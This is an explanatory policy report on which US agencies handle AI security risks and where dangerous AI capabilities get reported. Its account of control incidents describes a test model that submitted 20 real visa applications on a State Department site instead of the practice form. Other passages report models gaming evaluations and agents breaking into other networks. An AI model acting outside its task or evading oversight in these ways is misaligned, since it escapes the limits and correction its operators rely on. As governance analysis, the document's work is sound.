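# Who in the US government is responsible for AI security risk, and where dangerous AI capabilities should be reported

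## What is a dangerous AI capability, and what is a disclosure channel?

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could seriously harm public safety or national security, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A disclosure channel is an agreed way to report evidence of such a capability, before it becomes public, to people who can act on it. Most discussion of both topics is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop.

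Several US federal agencies deal with these models, and three come up often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The administration renamed the center in 2026 and now abbreviates it CAISSI. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects signals intelligence and protects national security systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. Federal documents from the autumn of 2026 often use "super intelligence" for what most people would call "advanced AI".

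### Four kinds of AI security risk

"AI security risk" can mean any of four things, and they call for different skills and often different agencies.

The most familiar danger is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm. The main worries are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The same abilities also help defenders, since a flaw must be found before it can be exploited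 or repaired. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before offensive abilities spread. OpenAI has an interest in that picture because it sells the models, but it is hard to dispute that they can be used for both attack and defense.

Theft of the model is a separate problem. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or stop them from removing its safeguards. The theft may not hurt anyone at the time, but the developer can no longer contain any misuse that follows.

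Another category is attacks on AI systems. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in a model's training data), backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers). It separates these from failures that involve no attacker, such as user error. Model extraction could just as well count as theft.

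Finally, a model can act outside its developer's control without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls this a "control incident". It defines the term as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) take significant actions that neither their operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the limits the operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load,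 the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its own systems were never compromised.

The four overlap. A thief steals a model to misuse it, and an agent that breaks out of a test environment may use the same hacking skills that make people worry about misuse. A single capability can therefore matter to several agencies for different reasons.

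### How people find a capability, and why the finding is awkward

A finding is evidence that a model has a dangerous capability or has behaved dangerously. It can come from a test, an incident or ordinary use. The finder is whoever discovers that evidence. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) includes AI company staff, government evaluators, contract testers and independent security researchers among possible finders.

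Many findings come from evaluations, in which testers set a model a fixed series of tasks and score the results. Red-teaming is less structured, with testers acting as adversaries and trying to draw out behaviour the developer meant to prevent. Both methods have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release. Other findings come from incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of the recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

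Findings are also usually inconclusive. Nobody has a settled way to turn a test score into a level of risk, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that this makes it even harder to draw red lines around capabilities. Testers often conclude only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and a finder may have a result that looks alarming without knowing whether the danger is real.

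Publishing knowledge of a danger informs defenders and attackers at the same time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines which side gains more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. How much defenders gain depends on the same two factors, and also on whether an effective remedy exists and how easily it spreads.

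On this account, disclosing software flaws generally helps security. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Disclosure is harder to justify for many misuses of AI. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would on balance harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

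That argument offers a framework with illustrations rather than a measurement, and it was developed for research papers and the text generators of 2019. For the models of 2026, the answer depends on the capability. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use an early warning to find and patch many of the same flaws first. If it gives real help with a pathogen, there may be no quick remedy, and the details are more useful to an attacker. In both cases defenders benefit from hearing first, which is the reason for having a disclosure channel.

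### How software security handles the same problem

Cybersecurity has long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever discovers a flaw reports it privately so that the maker can fix it before anyone publishes it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* has five steps.

1. CISA collects reports, checks them for duplicates and catalogues them.
2. Its analysts and the vendor work out what the flaw is and how much risk it carries.
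3. The vendor develops a fix, with CISA coordinating.
4. Where possible, users get time to test and install the fix.
5. CISA, the vendor and the person who reported the flaw disclose it simultaneously.

CISA acts as the coordinator here, receiving reports, judging their urgency and passing them on. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch is available.

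The arrangement depends on trust as much as on procedure. CISA and partner agencies' *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises software makers to promise "safe harbor", meaning they will treat good-faith research as authorised and will not sue over it. It also warns against keeping a flaw secret too long, because attackers may discover it independently and a leak becomes more likely as more people know of it.

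A dangerous capability fits this procedure badly, first because it is hard to fix. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or restrict who may use it, but these measures usually leave the underlying ability in place, and that ability is often what customers pay for. A capability also may not count as a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of some policy, explicit or implicit. A model that finds software weaknesses for a security team violates no policy, yet it would do the same for an attacker. The paper also compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and sorts what each accepts into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents. Capabilities have no separate category, although "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, comes close.

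The developer may also have already published the model's weights, in which case copies sit on machines it does not control and no update will reach them. A 45-day disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to produce a patch, so it has little purpose when no patch is coming.

The people who must respond to a dangerous capability may also be outside the company that developed the model. If the capability is biological, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more strictly. If it is a cyber capability, every organisation running software the model could break into has to respond. Kraprayoon and colleagues treat these "defenders" as a separate group that includes both AI companies and government agencies, and suggest that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration take the lead on nuclear weapons. Someone outside government who discovers a capability can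 hardly be expected to know how to reach all of them. Warning more defenders also raises the risk of the leak that CISA and partner agencies describe. Any channel for reporting capabilities faces this tradeoff, which is milder for a flaw in one company's product.

Companies' disclosure programmes do not fill the gap. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, found that 36% of vendors had no disclosure channel and only 5% included safety risks in the scope of vulnerability reporting.

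### Five things people confuse

Public debate tends to run together several ways in which information about a dangerous model can travel.

| | What sets it off | Who supplies the information | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | A new model is nearly ready | The developer, by giving testers access | Learning what the model can do |
| Vulnerability report | A flaw in a piece of software or an AI system | Usually a researcher or user | Getting the flaw fixed |
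| Incident report | Harm or a near miss that has already happened | The developer or the organisation affected | Limiting damage and finding the cause |
| Whistleblowing | An insider's belief that an employer is hiding or mishandling a danger | An employee or contractor, often against the employer's wishes | Bringing out what the employer withholds |
| Capability disclosure | Evidence that a model can do something dangerous, harm or no harm | Any finder | Giving defenders time to prepare |

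One event can call for several kinds of disclosure. For example, a model under test might discover an unknown flaw in another company's software and use it to enter a third company's network. The software's maker would need a vulnerability report. The company whose network the model entered would need to be told about the incident, and the government may need to be told too. The model's ability to do this unaided is a capability finding, which concerns everyone who runs similar software. If the developer doesn't disclose what happened, an employee who reports it is a whistleblower.

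US law mainly covers incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement for developers to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities or dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some state laws cover AI incidents but define them narrowly, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that none of the breakouts by AI agents so far has clearly met those definitions. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue for capability reports because a report made only after harm occurs cannot prevent the first serious case. Incident reports do have the advantage of being based on something that happened, whereas anyone acting on a capability report must rely on a forecast.

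Capability disclosure is still needed when models are tested before release, because testing may not cover every developer or catch everything. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before release, but taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the possible gaps: major developers may decline, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to reveal the risks. A researcher who discovers a dangerous capability six months after release would also still need a way to report it.

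The federal government's arrangements for AI rest largely on executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order can assign tasks and set up new bodies, but only with powers and money that Congress has already granted, so it cannot require a company to report anything unless an existing statute authorizes it. A later president can also cancel an order. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report some test results, but President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

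For the United States, this raises the questions of which part of the government is responsible when an AI model turns out to be dangerous, and whom the person who discovers the danger should tell.

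## Which federal agency is responsible for which AI risk?

No federal agency is responsible for AI security risk as a whole. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. No agency is clearly responsible for the risks from biological weapons or from AI systems that act outside their developers' control. This division of responsibility dates mostly from June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum three days apart. It replaced a Biden administration system built around the Commerce Department. That system covered more kinds of danger, but its main reporting rule never took effect.

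### The Commerce Department's role in 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they were protecting the weights and how the models had performed in red-team tests. For this requirement, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from companies about industries important to national defense. The requirement applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that type might still be dangerous. The order also directed the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and Homeland Security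 to assess how AI could help people make such weapons.

Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to conduct testing. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the results.

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. It would have covered any US company or individual that was training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold or planned to within six months. It would also have covered owners of AI training clusters that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 300 gigabits a second. Everyone covered would have notified BIS each quarter.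 BIS would then have sent them questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, with answers due within 30 days.

The rule, backed by statute, would have given one federal office regular test results, but it had weaknesses as an early warning system. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability just after filing might not have had to report it for nearly three months. Only developers and cluster owners would have had to report, so the rule would not have helped an employee or outside researcher with a finding. The threshold was also based on how much computing went into a model, which is at best a rough guide to what the model can do.

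In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided AI testing among agencies by subject. The AI Safety Institute was the main contact for developers and ran voluntary tests. The NSA handled classified testing of cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration handled nuclear and radiological risks. The institute shared work on chemical and biological risks with the Energy and Homeland Security departments.

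The memorandum also made the institute responsible for notifying the developer if any agency concluded that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, and for recommending ways to reduce the risk. It did not create an equivalent channel for outside researchers to report such findings to the government.

### What the Trump administration dropped and kept in 2025

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, which ended its reporting requirement. Three days later he ordered his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order (the instruction is reproduced in the notes on CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors the US Code). BIS never finalized its rule. In June 2025 Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and kept it as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Memorandum 25 remained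 in effect for another year.

The administration released its own plan in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures among the plan's priorities. The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. CISA was to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident. To reduce biological risks, the plan relied heavily on companies that make DNA to order. Institutions receiving federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screen their customers.

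It also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to share information about AI-related threats with operators of critical infrastructure. Homeland Security was to lead the center, with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centers, where companies exchange warnings about attacks.

The plan was a list of recommended actions, so none of it had legal force by itself. Less than a year later, Trump ordered something similar to the proposed centre, and this time he put the Treasury Department first.

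### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It distinguishes officials who "shall" do something from officials they must consult. Consulted officials can object but cannot veto, so this wording largely determines who decides.

Section 2 covers the defense of computer systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, must prioritize protecting the networks that handle classified, intelligence and military work. The Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War, must do the same for its own systems. CISA is responsible for the civilian side, and had 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies, along with other guidance. The guidance was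 meant to expand AI-based defensive services and help states and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to them. Where appropriate, that access could extend to covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities pass the order's threshold. CISA issues the directives itself, but had to consult the White House budget office, the national security adviser and the National Cyber Director.

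Section 2(d) provides for the clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and organise the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The section doesn't make clear who is in charge, because its commas allow two readings. Either Treasury forms the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, or Treasury, the NSA and CISA form it jointly and consult only the National Cyber Director. The Congressional Research Service treats Treasury as the lead agency and notes that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order gives no reason for choosing a finance ministry, although banks are frequent targets of cyberattacks.

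Under two smaller clauses, the budget office had to look for existing federal grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, and the Office of Personnel Management had to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists.

Section 3, on frontier models, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Only developers can use this process. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced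 the framework in August but decided not to publish it.

The director of the NSA makes the most important decision in the order, the determination on covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. Commerce is not on that list. The order mentions Commerce only once, as a department that Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult through NIST when they design the process and the framework, and it never mentions CAISI.

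By contrast, the order gives the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, no decisions of his own to make. He heads the White House office that advises the president on cyber policy. Nearly every clause about civilian systems and frontier models mentions his position, but only as someone to consult or coordinate with. He can see almost everything the agencies do under the order.

Section 4, which has no deadline, requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Those offences generally require that a person acted knowingly or with intent, so they fit a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank much better than a developer whose agent entered the bank's network during a test that went wrong.

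Under the order's terms, Section 3 does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Nobody can enforce the order in court, so a researcher could not use it to sue an agency that ignored a warning. Agencies must also fund the work from existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models and cyber threats would accumulate in federal systems, which could themselves become targets.

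### What the June memorandum asks of the intelligence agencies and the FBI

The other document of June 2026 is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5. It mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. It also ended Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). This removed the basis for the old division of testing by subject and for the AI Safety Institute's task of telling developers about dangerous results. The public text replaces neither, though Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days.

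The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies, received several tasks. One is to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. This would cover a dangerous capability in a Chinese model, but not the same capability in an American one.

Another task is to protect models from theft. The DNI, the Defense and Energy secretaries and the NSA's director had 120 days to develop partnerships with companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The NSA works through its AI Security Center. Partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. They should also cover "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. This is the clearest federal assignment for model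 theft, but it covers only companies that agree to take part.

The DNI must also work with the Defense Department and the NSA on a strategy for managing AI risk and on standard methods for testing AI. Both apply to the "national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The memorandum requires AI systems that these agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as possible to monitor and correct. This requirement does not cover an unreleased model running in its developer's own data centre unless the government adopts it.

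The memorandum gives the FBI no duty of its own. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, wrote that Trump had directed the FBI and the DNI's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In the memorandum, that phrase describes partnerships that the national security enterprise as a whole should maintain. The report isn't wrong, because the FBI belongs to that group through its intelligence work, but the memorandum mentions the bureau's director only in its list of addressees. The secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services are not on that list.

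The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures, attacks or data loss in AI systems. The public text never uses the term again, so it does not assign the task to any agency, but the annex may.

The memorandum's strongest leverage over companies is government spending. Defense and intelligence leaders must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence, so the government could still learn about dangers from a company that has lost its other contracts.

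### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, the White House used a voluntary accord to address how AI companies run themselves, which neither June document had required them to change. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that the standards include protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

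The accord leaves enforcement to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it. A company that finds its own controls inadequate has strong commercial reasons to hide this, and the published descriptions of the accord include no requirement to tell an agency.

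Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026). None of the four leaders comes from CISA, Commerce or the health department.

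The Force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". These topics include much of what Executive Order 14409 leaves out, but the council is advisory and can only study them. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in the opinion article *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that the Force's own task reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how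 Washington should respond.

Two jobs inside the Force directly concern reporting. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a reporting system for AI companies. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Michael's office and the NSA are separate parts of the Defense Department, so a developer may show a model's cyber capabilities to the NSA but report its failures to Michael's office.

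The Force has already addressed one case, in which an Anthropic test model filed visa applications on a real government website. Its leaders responded by warning companies generally that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". But the Force has no statute behind it, so it cannot compel companies to do anything. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the October meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

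Its leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include publicly promising independent audits and then skipping them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies can withhold contracts. These powers give companies a reason to cooperate, but neither creates a general duty to report a dangerous capability.

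### Responsibilities by risk

The table shows which agency is responsible for each of four tasks for the main risks. "None" means that no public order, memorandum or statute clearly assigns the task to an agency with respect to AI. An agency may still do some of the work on its own initiative, and the classified testing framework and annex may assign more than the public texts do. Section numbers refer to the order or memorandum, and citations with "U.S.C." refer to the US Code.

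| Risk | Testing models or defenses | Receiving reports | Warning others | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA, Treasury and CISA, if the developer volunteers (Executive Order 14409, section 3) | Software flaws: CISA (6 U.S.C. 659) and the clearinghouse (Executive Order 14409, section 2(d)). Capabilities: none | CISA (6 U.S.C. 659) | CISA for civilian federal networks (44 U.S.C. 3553); Justice Department for crimes (18 U.S.C. 1030) |
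| Biological and chemical | CAISI, if the developer volunteers (AI Action Plan; no specific statute) | None | None | An attack: FBI (18 U.S.C. 175 and 229) and the health department (42 U.S.C. 300hh). A capability: none |
| Nuclear | CAISI with expert agencies, if the developer volunteers (AI Action Plan; no specific statute) | None | None | Crimes with nuclear material: FBI (18 U.S.C. 831). A capability: none |
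| Model theft | NSA, Defense, Energy and the DNI, with willing companies (NSPM-11, section 4(c)) | FBI, as a crime report (18 U.S.C. 1831 and 1832) | NSA, Defense, Energy and the DNI, with willing companies (NSPM-11, section 4(c)) | FBI and Justice Department (18 U.S.C. 1030, 1831 and 1832) |
| Loss of control | None | None yet; Emil Michael is to build a system (Super Intelligence Force; no specific statute) | None | None, unless the AI system enters someone else's network, when CISA can offer help (6 U.S.C. 659) |

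Most of the agencies in the right-hand column act after an attack or a crime. The FBI can investigate someone who is building a biological weapon, whether or not an AI model helped. It is much less clear who should act on evidence that a model could help someone build one, before anyone has tried.

### Biology and loss of control

The order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities alone. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through the hard parts of making a pathogen but has unremarkable hacking skills. That model would not be covered, so the 30-day early access would not apply. The developer could still approach CAISI, which tests models by agreement. But no public document names an office that must take the finding, decide how urgent it is and alert DNA suppliers or public health officials. The words "biological", "chemical" and "nuclear" do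 not appear in either the executive order or the public text of the memorandum.

Starting with cyber had some advantages. The evidence of misuse is stronger there, an early warning can lead to patches, and a narrow order is easier to carry out in 60 days. But defenders need more notice of a biological threat than of a cyber one, and under the current arrangement they may well get less. Biden's division of responsibilities had faults, but it set a lower reporting threshold for biological models and named the agencies that would test them.

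The nuclear gap is less serious because ordinary controls on nuclear material provide most of the protection, and the Energy Department already has specialists who could judge a worrying result. The old memorandum required them to do so. Its replacement includes the Energy secretary in the partnerships on model security but assigns no one to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

Loss of control falls between agencies for a different reason. Cybersecurity law is written for incidents with an attacker, and a control incident may have no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA have published guidance on how developers should prepare for control incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to report them. The June memorandum's controllability requirement applies to systems the government adopts, and Section 4 of the executive order is aimed at people who misuse AI. If an agent breaks out of a test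 and enters another company's network, that company can ask CISA for help as it would after any intrusion. If the same agent evades oversight but stays within the developer's own systems, no outside organisation has been harmed, and under the public documents nobody has to report it to any agency. Michael's system could change this if "other issues" turns out to cover such incidents and companies use the system.

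In cyber, by contrast, too many agencies are involved. A developer whose model turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding software flaws could reasonably consider reporting it to Treasury, the NSA, CISA or the Force. The executive order's framework for frontier models doesn't define a role for an outside researcher with the same finding.

### CISA's mandate and staff

Of these agencies, CISA most resembles a public emergency service for computer networks. Congress created it in 2018 from an older part of Homeland Security. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to the military or intelligence services. It mostly advises private companies and shares warnings with them. Running a disclosure channel for AI would require much the same skills as CISA's existing work on software flaws.

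CISA lost nearly 30% of its staff in the year after Trump took office in January 2025, falling from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 through buyouts, resignations, transfers and dismissals. In an internal memo in November 2025, its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said that about 40% of jobs in key areas were vacant and set out plans to recruit in 2026.

Executive Order 14409 then added work but no money. For staff, it relied on the Tech Force, which launched in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the Tech Force had hired ten people in total by early June, after several weeks of recruiting specifically for cyber skills. Even if all ten had gone to CISA, they would have replaced about 1% of the people it had lost.

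## Who tests frontier models for the government, the Commerce Department or the NSA?

Both test frontier models, and both depend on developers to volunteer unreleased ones. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA's new programme uses classified methods and tests only for cyber capabilities. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has also decided which models count as covered frontier models. This has moved the most important federal judgement about a new model from a small civilian office to an intelligence agency. The NSA knows far more about hacking, but the public can't see its results, and it has its own uses for the software flaws that these models find.

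### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI can test unreleased models only because companies have agreed to let it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Elon Musk's company xAI had an agreement by March 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) explained that the deal was awkward because Musk's government cost-cutting drive was threatening the institute at the time. Most of the institute's employees were on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. Support from Congress and the technology industry helped the institute survive.

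CAISI later renegotiated the older agreements to match the administration's AI Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings.

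Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn only that the safeguards worked that time. They also need to know what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to provide expertise it lacks. Members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies. They can take part in tests and regularly give feedback, so the NSA was involved in Commerce's testing before Trump gave the agency its own programme. TRAINS is the closest the government has to a single group in which biologists, nuclear specialists and hackers examine the same model. But NIST describes it as a group for testing and advice, and no public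 document makes it responsible for warning anyone when a test produces an alarming result.

Outsiders have little evidence of what the private tests achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents with their mid-2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these documents listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what to include, so CAISI may have found problems that they left out.

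### What the published tests show

All the model assessments that CAISI has published under that name evaluate Chinese models by comparing them with American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found the model about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, came closer. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than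 the American models' safeguards did.

In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a route that its designers had planted.

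These results help estimate how long defenders have after a dangerous capability appears in a closed American model before anyone can download a model that has it. For the cyber skills of Opus 4.6, the delay was about four months. But Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models of the summer, so the delay can be longer after a sudden advance. A finder deciding how urgently to report something would want this estimate, and people without a clearance can't get it from a classified test.

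### CAISI's budget, directors and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work the Action Plan gave it.

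The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House had him removed four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, was in charge when CAISI signed the May agreements. Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. In May the Commerce Department also deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

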